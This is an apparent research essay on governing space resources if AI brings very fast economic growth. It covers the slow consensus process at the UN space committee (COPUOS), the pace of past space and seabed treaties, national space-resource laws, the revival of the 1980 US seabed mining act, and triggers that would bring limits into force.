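Even if an actor has a decisive advantage, its officials, engineers and judges might take a law or a long-standing promise seriously when no foreign power could enforce it. They might also sacrifice little by sharing. A country that controlled all of the Sun's output could give away 1% and leave the recipients with around 190 billion times the power the whole world uses today. A leader only slightly inclined to be generous might agree to that if somebody had already made it the expected thing to do, but one who wanted to dominate everyone probably wouldn't, because the gift would give rivals the means to recover.

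In the formula, a decisive advantage mainly lowers P(R | F and S), since the treaty may still exist without affecting the only actor who matters. The advantage lowers this probability less for interventions that work inside the leading country or company.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

In Forethought's work on the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a broader version of the obsolescence argument. On this argument, if superintelligence turns against people, nothing else matters, and if it doesn't, people can use it to solve their other problems. So it seems people should work on making AI safe and leave everything else until later.

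They accept this for many problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand can help only the patients who need one before then. Much of space law is probably similar. Nobody needs to draft a detailed property code for Mercury in 2026, because lawyers with far better AI could do it well before anyone arrived there.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation can't wait if a problem arrives before AI that can handle it. Their main example is a human power grab. A president or company head might take control using moderately capable AI, and later systems would then work for the usurper. Space governance fits this argument less well, because most large-scale mining would come after AI had become very capable. Governments could also postpone part of the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond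 the solar system for now, which would give people time to consider the question with help from more capable AI.

Some opportunities close early even when the problem arrives late, and MacAskill and Moorhouse place space governance in this group. One reason is that early decisions can set precedents for later ones. They wrote in March 2025 that states were likely to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. They based this mostly on what senior international civil servants had told them. The last agreement of similar importance had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. They also expect decisions soon on who owns what a company mines from an asteroid, and these could guide decisions about much larger resources.

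It is uncertain whether a precedent set for a few tonnes of ore would apply to a whole planet. The Outer Space Treaty may have lasted so long partly because nobody could mine anything in space. An old rule is a convenient starting point for negotiators in a hurry, but a country that stands to gain a planet has a strong reason to argue that the rule was never meant to cover planets.

Another reason to begin early is that institutions move slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A five-year negotiation would then span as much technological change as fifty years at today's pace. People also take years to train, and terms of office last for years, so officials in office when the intelligence explosion begins may still be there to make the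 most important decisions.

AI could shorten some of this. The same work describes AI negotiators that look at both sides' secrets, produce a deal and forget everything else. Monitoring systems could check that each side kept its word. With these tools, countries might reach agreements that are impossible today. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up the creation of treaties and institutions. Drafting would presumably take minutes, but legislatures would still have to vote, and leaders would still have to trust the result.

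Early work can also improve the help that people later get from AI. Researchers can prepare clear questions and collect the relevant data, and governments can remove rules that stop officials from using advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting useful advice even a few months earlier could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion. For space, this favours modest work, such as setting out the main options for sharing asteroids and the objections to each. A superintelligence could quickly redo this analysis, but someone would first have to think to ask for it.

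### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse's remaining reason for acting early is that a promise to share works as insurance. They imagine the United States and China promising that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having all of them.

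Both options give the country 20% on average, so the argument depends on diminishing returns. A country gains more from its first trillion tonnes of metal than from its tenth. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit grows with the square root of the share and that getting everything is worth 1. A guaranteed fifth is then worth 0.45 and a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2, so the country should accept the deal.

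A side offered a fifth of everything should refuse the deal once it puts its own chance of winning the race above 45%. If it were offered half, it should refuse only above 71%. An even split therefore stays acceptable at higher levels of confidence than a lopsided one. Agreement still becomes harder as one side grows more confident, and it may become impossible well before the race is over.

A government might not see diminishing returns to resources at all. If a rival with 80% of the resources could later take the other 20%, a guaranteed 20% would be worth very little compared with winning outright. A promise to share would then need protection against the stronger party, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it is very hard to make such promises credible.

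The United States already leads fairly clearly in space because SpaceX dominates launches, so American negotiators have less reason to insure against losing. But launch capacity today doesn't determine who will have the most capable AI or the most robots in fifteen years. On the Forethought podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss a case in which China pulls ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion and the United States tries to make up for it in space. If each country led in one area, each would have something to offer and a reason to fear the other's lead. A deal that covered both AI and space might then be easier to reach than one about space alone.

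80,000 Hours gives another reason for optimism. A particular country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to any distant date, so its government should care less about gains in the far future. It might therefore give up claims to other star systems fairly readily to show goodwill. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that governments may not act this way in practice, and that an agreement to give up these claims might not last long enough to matter.

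Short timelines weaken this argument. A government that expects probes to leave in 2040 has a strong reason to think about its share. Advocates need officials to take rapid expansion seriously enough to negotiate, but officials who do will bargain harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a clause requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system might pass with little objection, because hardly anyone in space law is thinking about such missions. That would probably change if the subject drew more attention.

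### Whether space matters early enough

Forethought has become doubtful that now is the time to work on space governance. Its "Concrete projects" list ranks a space governance institute seventh of eight proposals, in rough order of enthusiasm. Forethought is "much less confident" that space governance matters right now than that the other ideas do, because space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion. It is still running a research fellowship on the subject, partly to find out whether the doubt is justified.

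A rule could be ready in time, stay in force and reach the right government, and still achieve little because later officials would have adopted something just as good anyway. This is a different problem from washout. If the economy doubled every year, officials might have superhuman advice for years before industry had strong reasons to leave Earth. So Δ could be close to zero even if all the probabilities in the formula were high.

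Forethought also gives reasons why space might matter sooner. Data centres in orbit could affect which country leads in AI, or whether governments can enforce an AI treaty. Decisions about mining the Moon could shape later decisions about everything else in space. Governments might also explicitly divide up other star systems while negotiating a new world order after superintelligence, perhaps because AI advisers had told heads of state how valuable those systems were. These negotiations could happen long before any probe was ready to leave.

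## Negotiation by consensus at the United Nations

All the major space powers already belong to COPUOS, the UN's space committee, which dates from 1958 and had 110 member states in 2026. In *Is COPUOS at a turning point?*, an article for the trade publication SpaceNews, Jenet, Schuman and colleagues (2026) call it the only global forum where established and emerging space countries discuss technical, legal and policy questions together. COPUOS is also slow, and in 2026 its members struggled even to agree on records of their own meetings.

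### How a proposal moves through COPUOS

COPUOS takes every decision by consensus, which *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) defines as 100% agreement. The chair presents a proposal, asks whether anyone objects, and treats silence as agreement. A country that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it even if every other country wants it.

A proposal for sharing asteroids would have to get through five steps:

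1. Diplomats get the subject onto the agenda of the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee, which meets in February, or the Legal Subcommittee, which meets in spring. One objector can keep it off.
2. The subcommittee sets up a working group and agrees on its mandate and work plan. One objector can narrow either of these, and can later insist that disputed words stay in square brackets.
3. The subcommittee endorses the working group's results and adopts a report on its own session. Delegates can object to any paragraph, or to a single phrase.
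4. The full committee goes through the same process in June. Its report also fixes the agenda for the following year, so a quarrel over one subject can hold up all the others.
5. The General Assembly considers a resolution on space each autumn. Countries can vote at this stage, so one objector can no longer block the text. It can still ignore the result, because these resolutions are recommendations.

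Proposals can narrow during negotiation, as one on space traffic did in 2025. Germany and a coalition of 21 countries wanted a study group on space traffic rules. According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), delegates disagreed about the group's scope, partly over whether it should only compile existing national rules or try to create new ones, and passed the decision up to the full committee. States agreed that year only to collect information.

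Supporters of a blocked text can take it to a vote in the General Assembly, but this has a poor record. In 1982 the Assembly adopted principles on satellite television by 107 votes to 13. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, which were among the countries best placed to broadcast from orbit, voted against them.

Consensus also gets harder as the committee grows. COPUOS had 28 members when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, a committee of 28 would approve it about 75% of the time and a committee of 110 about 33% of the time. Countries don't object independently, since many follow their regional group, but Martinez also thinks growth has slowed decisions and weakened the agreements members reach.

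The consensus rule has some merit. In the Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS*, the Pakistani delegate Hasan Abbas defends it because it makes outcomes durable. It also gives other states a veto. The United States, as the leading space power, has one in practice under any voting rule, because an agreement on asteroids that it rejects won't bind the companies most likely to reach them.

### The working group on space resources

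The current test of consensus negotiation is a working group on space resources in the Legal Subcommittee. The subcommittee began discussing legal models for space resources in 2017, after the United States passed its 2015 law, and set up the group in 2021. In 2022, members agreed on a five-year work plan ending in 2027. The group is meant to gather information, study existing law, and draft an initial set of recommended principles, which the General Assembly could then adopt. The group can also recommend further work, including on sharing benefits. Even if it finishes on schedule, the committee will have taken ten years to produce a non-binding text.

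Steven Freeland, an emeritus professor of law who now chairs the group, wrote the first draft in March 2025. COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) has two parts. The first part contains ten principles that members seemed broadly to agree on. Many restate the Outer Space Treaty, but some go further. For example, a country would have to tell the UN and the public where it was mining and what it found, consult any country that expected harmful interference, and restore mining sites as far as practicable.

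The second part collects provisions on which members did not agree. One addresses the main legal question that the Outer Space Treaty left open, and would confirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Another would let a mining country declare a temporary safety zone around its site. Members had not even agreed on a list of subjects that a later revision might cover, which included ownership rights, benefit sharing and an international body to license mining.

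Two details of the draft principles matter a great deal if expansion is fast. First, the definition of space resources covers materials such as minerals, water and gases, but bracketed words would exclude solar energy and satellite orbits. If those words stay, the principles would regulate mining an asteroid to build solar collectors but not the use of sunlight, the most valuable resource in the solar system for an economy that doubles every year. Second, a disputed provision under which states would avoid "the destruction of a celestial body" would also apply to dismantling Mercury, although diplomats presumably had small asteroids in mind.

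The drafting has been laborious. *Updated initial draft set of recommended principles* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), prepared after the May 2025 session, shows the original text in black, changes made during meetings in green, and proposals not yet discussed in detail in blue. In October it was still unresolved whether extraction counts as appropriation (Space Renaissance International, *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, 2025).

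In April 2026 the group held four formal and four informal meetings during the Legal Subcommittee's session, plus three more around it. Freeland's report, in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, set out a plan for a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings before the next session, aiming for consensus by 2027. The draft came out on 24 September, the day of the first of those meetings. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, finds that Freeland selected, combined or removed many of the earlier alternatives, although members can still reopen any part of the draft.

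### The three sessions of 2026

While this group made progress, the wider committee struggled to agree. In February the United States told the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee that it would no longer accept the term "developing countries" and preferred "countries in special situations". China and others wanted to keep the old term. The subcommittee adopted only a procedural report, which lists decisions and progress but leaves out the usual account of what countries said. Jenet and colleagues saw broad agreement on many technical and policy issues, and thought the difficulty came from the challenge to long-standing language.

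The language matters, though. At the June plenary, China cited a 1996 General Assembly declaration under which cooperation in space should take particular account of the needs of developing countries. If governments ever divide space resources by need, they will have to name the countries that receive more. In arguing over two words, they are already having a small version of that argument, although there is nothing to allocate yet.

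The Legal Subcommittee had the same problem in April. It adopted a short report without the disputed substance, and its chair put countries' views in a separate summary. Delegates discussed the result in June, in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 851th meeting* (2026). China blamed "the abuse by one country of the Vienna tradition of consensus". Canada welcomed the compromise and thought it could save time in future, while Italy wanted everyone to treat it as an exception. The subcommittee did endorse the space resources group's report, so the dispute hadn't stopped the drafting.

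Something similar had happened in 2024. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), the committee's secretariat, lists only a "procedural report" for that year's Legal Subcommittee in *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026). The full committee then endorsed the report by the space resources group's chair and vice-chair, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2024), and the work continued.

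The full committee couldn't rescue anything in June 2026 because it failed to adopt its own report. On the last afternoon, delegates had three hours to go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) records an American delegate objecting to the word "noted" in a summary because noting something is "a soft action". Russia objected to a Ukrainian addition about a training centre. Martinez reports that some translations had arrived only that afternoon because the UN is short of money. The shortage had also cut the session from eight days to seven.

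Without a report, COPUOS had no agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, the year the space resources group is due to finish. Italy, which chairs the committee, took on negotiating these in time for the General Assembly in October. Japan, Canada and Italy have said they want the principles finished by 2027. That still looks possible, since the group has kept its support and its chair has already dropped a lot of text. But a country could delay the principles at several points, for any reason.

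AI could help with translation and drafting, and might be faster than tired diplomats at finding wording that suits everyone. It would not have settled the dispute over the term "developing countries", because both sides understood the wording.

### How long treaties have taken

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the obvious precedent for a treaty on space resources. The Soviet Union proposed a treaty on the Moon in 1971, and COPUOS took eight years to agree on one. The agreement made the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Parties also promised to set up an international regime when mining was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably.

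COPUOS approved the Moon Agreement by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't block it, but they never signed it. In the United States, the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlements, lobbied against it because it feared that shared ownership would deter investors. China also stayed out, and France and India signed but never ratified. The agreement took effect in 1984 after five ratifications and still has fewer than twenty parties, none of which could mine the Moon alone. Countries may therefore approve a text in COPUOS without later accepting it as law.

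The seabed regime in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a closer match for a real allocation system. Its negotiators had to divide minerals that nobody owned and only a few rich countries could reach. They created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. A company would survey two sites of similar value and leave one for the Authority, which could mine it through its own enterprise or with developing countries. Companies would also have had to transfer technology and accept limits on production.

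The conference opened in December 1973 and adopted the convention in 1982. The United States voted against it, and most other industrial countries did not ratify it at first. In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that removed the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and gave industrial countries more power in the Authority. Most of those countries then joined, but the United States never did and has its own law for seabed mining.

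Rules drafted early can also miss things that later turn out to matter. In *Resource extraction in outer space*, Charlotte Verdon, a judicial fellow at the International Court of Justice, points out that the seabed rules cover only minerals. When diplomats negotiated them, scientists did not yet know about the deep-seabed organisms that get their energy from chemicals. Governments did not adopt a separate agreement on marine life beyond national waters until 2023. Leaving solar energy out of the space principles could be a similar mistake, although solar energy is already a known resource.

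The table shows when work started in January 2027 would finish if it took as long as similar work did in the past. The ten-year figure for remote sensing comes from *Space resources in the evolutionary course of space lawmaking* (2019), which compares today's dispute over space resources with an earlier one over photographing other countries from orbit.

| Negotiation | Time taken | Finish date for a 2027 start |
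|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, first treaty drafts to signature | 7 months | August 2027 |
| Moon Agreement, Soviet proposal to adoption | 8.5 years | Mid-2035 |
| Remote Sensing Principles, non-binding | About 10 years | 2037 |
| Moon Agreement, Soviet proposal to entry into force | 13 years | 2040 |
| Law of the Sea, opening conference to entry into force | 21 years | Late 2047 |

Suppose again that transformative AI arrives in 2030 and that annual doublings give industry reason to leave Earth from around 2040. A treaty that moved at the Moon Agreement's pace would take effect just as expansion began, and one that moved at the Law of the Sea's pace would be too late. With monthly doublings, everything in the table except the Outer Space Treaty would be too late. If transformative AI came in 2050, all of them would be in time, but they might not survive its arrival.

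Four negotiations are a small sample, and it may be skewed toward difficult ones because people remember those better. But the slow negotiations were the ones in which governments tried to settle who gets what, so a treaty on dividing asteroids would probably be closer to these than to the Outer Space Treaty.

### Why the Outer Space Treaty took only months

In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for space. It already included free exploration, non-appropriation and state responsibility for private activities. For more than two years afterward, the superpowers did little to turn the declaration into a treaty.

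In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty, and on 16 June the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space. The Americans accepted the wider scope. The Legal Subcommittee met in Geneva in July and had settled most of the text by September. During the General Assembly, the superpowers privately resolved the remaining issues, including access to each other's lunar bases and the use of military personnel in exploration. The Assembly approved the treaty on 19 December, and countries began signing on 27 January 1967. It took effect that October.

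COPUOS also worked by consensus when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, so consensus alone doesn't explain today's delays. The difference was that both superpowers wanted the treaty. Each feared the other's nuclear weapons in orbit, and neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first. The Soviet Union had made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966, and the United States followed in June. Renouncing claims to the Moon required little sacrifice and protected each side if the other won the race.

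The negotiators also kept the treaty easy to accept. It still allowed ballistic missiles to fly through space and spy satellites to operate. No country had to surrender a weapon already in orbit or accept a fixed share of anything. The negotiators could build on a 1961 General Assembly resolution that endorsed non-appropriation. Counting from that resolution, the process took just over five years.

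### Whether AI could create the same urgency

For AI to have a similar effect, leaders in Washington and Beijing would first have to believe that someone could seize large amounts of space resources within a few years. Negotiators have shown no sign of believing this. In the June 2026 debate, Britain argued that the principles should not try to resolve every issue that might arise as humanity expands beyond its own orbit, a sensible position if expansion takes a century.

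Both countries would also have to doubt that they would win, and the American lead in launches makes that harder than it was in 1966. They would need a rule simple enough to check. A ban on starting a certain kind of project until both agreed would be much easier to negotiate quickly than a formula for dividing the asteroid belt. Such a ban would still be harder to verify than a ban on claiming lunar territory, because a self-copying factory could start small and look like an ordinary mine.

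Companies also complicate a deal. In 1966 two governments controlled nearly all the rockets, but an American president might now have to impose the deal on SpaceX, perhaps while depending on its rockets to keep up with China.

The hardest condition to meet is that AI would have to alarm both governments before it gave either a decisive advantage. If growth speeds up over several years, there could be a long period when both can see what is coming but neither has won. If output doubles every month, industry goes from its first doubling to its seventh in about half a year, and even the Outer Space Treaty took seven months from first drafts to signature. Leaders might also be too busy with AI to spend those months on asteroids, in which case they would address space only as part of a wider bargain over AI.

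### What a slow process can produce early

The 1963 declaration is the best argument for continuing to work in COPUOS, even if the committee never produces a treaty on its own. When the superpowers suddenly wanted a treaty, they had a text that everyone had already accepted. Negotiators who need a treaty quickly in 2035 would benefit from having a similar text.

The space resources group already has working definitions, draft principles, and a written record of where countries disagree. Its members know, for instance, that a rule requiring consultation is fairly uncontroversial, while one confirming that extraction is legal is contested. An AI system could draft better clauses in minutes, but it would have a harder time finding out what the Brazilian government would accept if that government had never had to decide.

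*Space resources in the evolutionary course of space lawmaking* argues that an agreement need not be legally binding to become an influential part of space law. It cites the Remote Sensing Principles, on which countries split along similar lines and argued for a decade before adopting a text unanimously. However, the remote sensing dispute was about access to images, which countries can easily copy and share, unlike a tonne of platinum.

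The process almost certainly can't produce binding allocation early. The draft principles set no shares and create no fund or enforcement institution, and any member can block their addition. Even if all six extra meetings go well and the General Assembly adopts the principles in 2027, they won't require a company that captures an asteroid in 2040 to share any of it. Advocates of fair sharing would do better to push for modest changes, such as deleting the exclusion of solar energy or naming benefit sharing as a subject for later work. These would have some value even if the Vienna talks then stalled for years.

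### Whether distant questions are easier

These negotiations test the suggestion by 80,000 Hours that governments will readily give up distant claims to show goodwill. Its guide also suggests that weapons may be easier to ban before anyone has built them.

The record is mixed on whether states agree more easily while exploitation still looks remote. The Outer Space Treaty suggests they do, since the superpowers renounced territory that nobody had reached. So does the 1994 seabed agreement. In the 1970s companies expected to mine the ocean floor soon, and governments fought over the rules. By the early 1990s metal prices were low, mining looked remote, and a compromise became possible, although developing countries made most of the concessions.

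The Moon Agreement counts against the theory that governments agree more easily when the stakes are distant. In 1979, lunar mining was at least half a century away, yet the space powers still refused to commit themselves. The dispute over the phrase "developing countries" is even stronger evidence against the theory, because no country would have lost any resources by accepting the phrase. Governments care about precedents and symbols, and they have plenty of time to argue over both when a question is distant.

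A government's promise to give up other star systems may also be weak if it makes the promise because it expects nothing from them. Such a promise doesn't show that the government would keep its word once its probes were ready.

Adding a sentence or two on large-scale expansion while few governments care about it still seems worth trying, because it would take little effort. The most natural place is the final principle in the March 2025 draft, which lets states review the other principles as activities in space develop. The draft sets no date for a review and does not require one after any event, however large.

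## National space laws and clauses with triggers or end dates

In 2015 the US Congress took six and a half months to pass a law on who owns the material that companies mine from asteroids. COPUOS, the UN's space committee, will have spent ten years on the subject if it agrees on non-binding principles in 2027. A legislature can act while COPUOS is still negotiating because it needs only a majority, whereas COPUOS needs consensus. National laws bind only the people and companies under one country's jurisdiction, but these may include whoever reaches the asteroids first.

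### How a national law applies in space

The non-appropriation principle stops a country from governing the Moon as its own territory, but a country can still govern its own companies there. It does this mainly through licences, which are also how it meets its duty under Article VI to supervise those companies. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket, and an American company needs one even if it launches from another country. The FAA also reviews the rocket's payload, and can block a launch that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy interests.

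A company that launched anyway would risk losing its factories, bank accounts and future licences, which are all on Earth. This threat would weaken if industry in space could make its own parts and fuel, though the owners would presumably still live on Earth, where a court could enforce rulings against them.

A government can also recognise ownership of resources extracted in space. If a company sells water from a lunar crater and no law covers ownership, the buyer can't be sure that a court would treat the water as the seller's property. A statute recognising the company's ownership lets it sign contracts, borrow against future production and sue a thief, at least in its home courts.

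Four countries have passed laws of this kind:

- **United States, 2015.** The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell the space resources they obtain. The bill took from May to November, although members of Congress had introduced an earlier version in July 2014.
- **Luxembourg, 2017.** The law provides that people can own space resources, and ministers can authorise any company with a registered office in the country. It took about eight months. (80,000 Hours dates the law to 2020, when Luxembourg passed a broader one on space activities.)
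- **United Arab Emirates, 2019 and 2023.** The later rules protect the property rights of any company with its headquarters or a subsidiary in the country. The 2023 law was a decree, so there was no passage through a legislature to time.
- **Japan, 2021.** A company owns what it extracts under a plan that the government has approved. Parliament passed the law within weeks of its formal introduction, after members of several parties had worked out the text.

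None of these laws limits how much a company may take or makes it share anything with other countries. They can't settle a dispute between companies from different countries that want the same crater. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) proposes that every country register in advance any equipment bound for a celestial body, stating where it will go, when, and whether it will mine. In the United States, the FAA would run the register at first.

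The American act also named no agency to supervise mining. The FAA licenses the journey and another agency licenses the radio, but once the equipment has landed it is unclear who carries out the government's duty under Article VI. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, meant mainly to speed up launch licensing, that also told the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising new kinds of space activity. Anyone who wants to attach conditions to large-scale mining could try to include them in that process.

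The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, and the European Parliament's industry committee backed it in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026), the proposed rules focus on safety in orbit, the security of space systems and environmental harm such as debris. Resource ownership isn't among these subjects. Seventeen months after the proposal, the Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a final text.

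### The case for concentrating on American rules

Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer, argued in the 2022 online discussion of the 80,000 Hours guide that American policy deserved more attention than UN agreements. American regulations are more detailed than anything all UN members would sign, and regulators can enforce them. The 19 countries that had then joined the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles, accounted for 89% of the objects launched in 2021 (1,601 of 1,807). Wagner also thought today's regulators might keep their role as space activity spreads. The FAA, which now oversees rockets and space tourism, might one day regulate flights to Mars.

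Wagner still saw a use for universal treaties where a single defector could do enormous harm, for example by launching self-replicating probes. But many questions in space governance are about the path that the leading country and company will take, and Wagner expected those to be the United States and SpaceX. Short timelines strengthen the argument for national laws, because if transformative AI arrives in 2030, a bill that takes eight months is much more likely to be ready than a treaty that takes eight years.

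The argument depends on the United States staying ahead. An American statute wouldn't restrain a Chinese state company, and a strict one might help it catch up.

An administration can also set its own rules aside. The transportation secretary, who oversees the FAA, may waive licensing requirements, including the need for a licence, for a particular applicant if this would be safe and in the public interest. A government that was racing China and depended on SpaceX's rockets would be strongly tempted to decide that a waiver met both conditions.

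A strict American law might send some asteroid miners to Luxembourg, which designed its law to attract foreign space companies. SpaceX would find it harder to leave, because its launch sites are in the United States and the US government controls exports of rocket technology much as it controls exports of weapons. A mining company that moved to Luxembourg would probably still need an American rocket, and the FAA could then review its payload.

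### A seabed law that Washington revived after 45 years

The best evidence on whether a national resource law can outlast the circumstances that produced it comes from deep-seabed mining. In the 1970s, companies wanted to mine nodules, lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that lie on the deep seabed outside any country's waters. Negotiations on the Law of the Sea were dragging on, so the US Congress passed a stopgap law.

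Under the US *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore the seabed and permit them to mine it. A permit holder may "own, transport, use, and sell" the minerals it recovers. Congress also disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed itself. The 2015 space act includes both this right and the disclaimer, in nearly the same words.

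Congress described the seabed act as interim and transitional. Its stated purposes included encouraging a successful treaty and providing for a fund to share revenue with other countries. Permits could not allow commercial mining to begin before 1988. The interim period was supposed to end when a treaty took effect for the United States, but the country never joined one.

NOAA licensed companies to explore four seabed sites in 1984, then licensed no new sites for the next four decades. The companies later gave up two of the licences, and Lockheed Martin still holds the other two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), Lockheed put off work at sea because it wanted international recognition of its rights first.

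In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licences and permits under the act, and within a year the agency had reportedly received more than ten applications. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for a licence and a permit together. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) explains that officials had reserved an empty section of the regulations for this purpose in the 1980s. Of 1,736 individual written submissions on the change, 1,477 opposed it or seabed mining in general. NOAA adopted the change six and a half months after proposing it, and it took effect the same day.

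A Mongabay analysis of the main nodule field in the Pacific, published in The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that by October 2026 companies had applied to the United States for, or already held, an area about half the size of the one the international community had designated for mining. Most of the applications had come within 18 months, whereas the International Seabed Authority had been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some of the American claims overlap with sites that the Authority has already contracted out or holds in reserve for developing countries.

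The most advanced applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary. NOAA certified its exploration application, the step before granting a licence. Conservation groups sued in September 2026, arguing that NOAA had failed to release documents the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected decisions on its licence and its mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not yet permitted anyone to mine commercially.

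A federal court halted the administration's Pacific seabed mining plans on 30 November because regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered animals, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). The case seems to concern American waters, where a different statute applies, but it shows that courts can still delay a government that is trying to move quickly.

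### How far the seabed parallel goes

A statute can evidently go almost unused for 45 years and then become important within months. Congress didn't have to pass a new law in 2025, because the licensing power, the right to sell and an agency responsible for both already existed. The International Seabed Authority had still not finished its own mining rules.

Congress wanted the act to encourage a treaty, but the current administration is using it to work around the treaty that resulted. A small tax on mined nodules was meant to finance the revenue-sharing fund. Congress put a ten-year limit on the tax but not on the right to mine, and the tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything. Forty-five years after Congress legislated for an international system for sharing benefits, Trump asked officials in his order to report on whether one would be feasible.

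The act is weak evidence that a space law could survive transformative AI. The United States kept the same constitution and much the same courts and agencies between 1980 and 2025, and nothing in that period resembled an intelligence explosion. The act also gave companies permission to do something profitable, so nobody with much money had a reason to repeal it. A law that limited what companies could take would have powerful opponents. This is also a single case, which people know about because a president revived the law, and presumably many other forgotten statutes were never revived.

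Other governments don't have to respect American seabed licences. The Authority placed a protected area, where it bans mining, over part of one of Lockheed's sites. The Congressional Research Service (2024) took this as evidence that the licences lack international recognition. The Authority also maintains that its members have a duty not to recognise mining outside its system. Non-recognition could hurt a seabed miner, which needs ports, processing plants and buyers. An asteroid factory that turned metal into more factories would need none of these, so non-recognition would deter it much less.

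The Metals Company also shows how a company can look for a government whose rules suit it better. It first planned to mine under the Authority's rules with the sponsorship of Nauru, a Pacific island state, but turned to the American system in March 2025 after losing patience with the Authority. A space law could guard against this by copying the 1980 act's definition of an American company, which includes foreign companies that Americans control, so that moving the head office to Luxembourg would not be enough to escape the law.

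Another provision of the 1980 act could help national rules on sharing spread. It lets the United States recognise seabed licences from countries with compatible laws if those countries recognise American ones. A future space law could recognise licences only from countries whose companies also gave up, say, a tenth of what they extracted. Several spacefaring countries could reach common terms this way without the consent of all 110 members of COPUOS.

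### Clauses that wait for an event

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests adding clauses to new space laws that would have little effect today but a large one if expansion became very fast. One clause would require international consent for missions beyond the solar system and for any claim to own what lies there. An alternative would let probes leave it only if somebody had verified that they were for science and not for acquiring resources.

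Writing for Forethought, MacAskill also proposes trigger clauses, which take effect only when a stated event happens or a threshold is reached. For example, limits could begin once an intelligence explosion has started, or once the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. These clauses should be easier to pass than immediate limits, because a company with no asteroid mines loses nothing by accepting them. However, they are harder to draft than they look, as the 1% threshold illustrates.

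The world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023, so 1% was a little over $1 trillion. Whether the space economy is close to that depends on what counts as part of it.

| What counts as the space economy | Rough size in 2023 | Share of the world economy | Doublings needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space mining alone | $1 billion | 0.001% | 10 |
| The space industry, mostly satellites and related services | $350 billion | 0.3% | 1.6 |
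| The same, plus businesses on Earth that rely on satellites | About $600 billion | 0.6% | 0.8 |

Cutie and colleagues give the first two figures. The mining figure can't represent ore sales, because there are none. Television and satellite navigation could trigger a clause meant for the dismantling of asteroids if the clause used the broadest definition. With the narrowest definition, it wouldn't apply until mining had grown a thousandfold.

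If the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, it would need fewer than seven more doublings to match it. If Earth's economy didn't grow in the meantime, that would take under seven years with annual doublings, or under seven months with monthly ones. Official figures on the space economy tend to appear at least a year late, so with monthly doublings it could overtake Earth's before statisticians reported that it had reached 1%.

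A percentage threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by never triggering the clause even if the space economy grows a lot. Suppose the space economy is 0.5% of Earth's and both double every year. After seven years, the space economy is 128 times as large, or almost two-thirds the size of Earth's economy at the start, but its share is still 0.5% because Earth's economy has grown equally fast.

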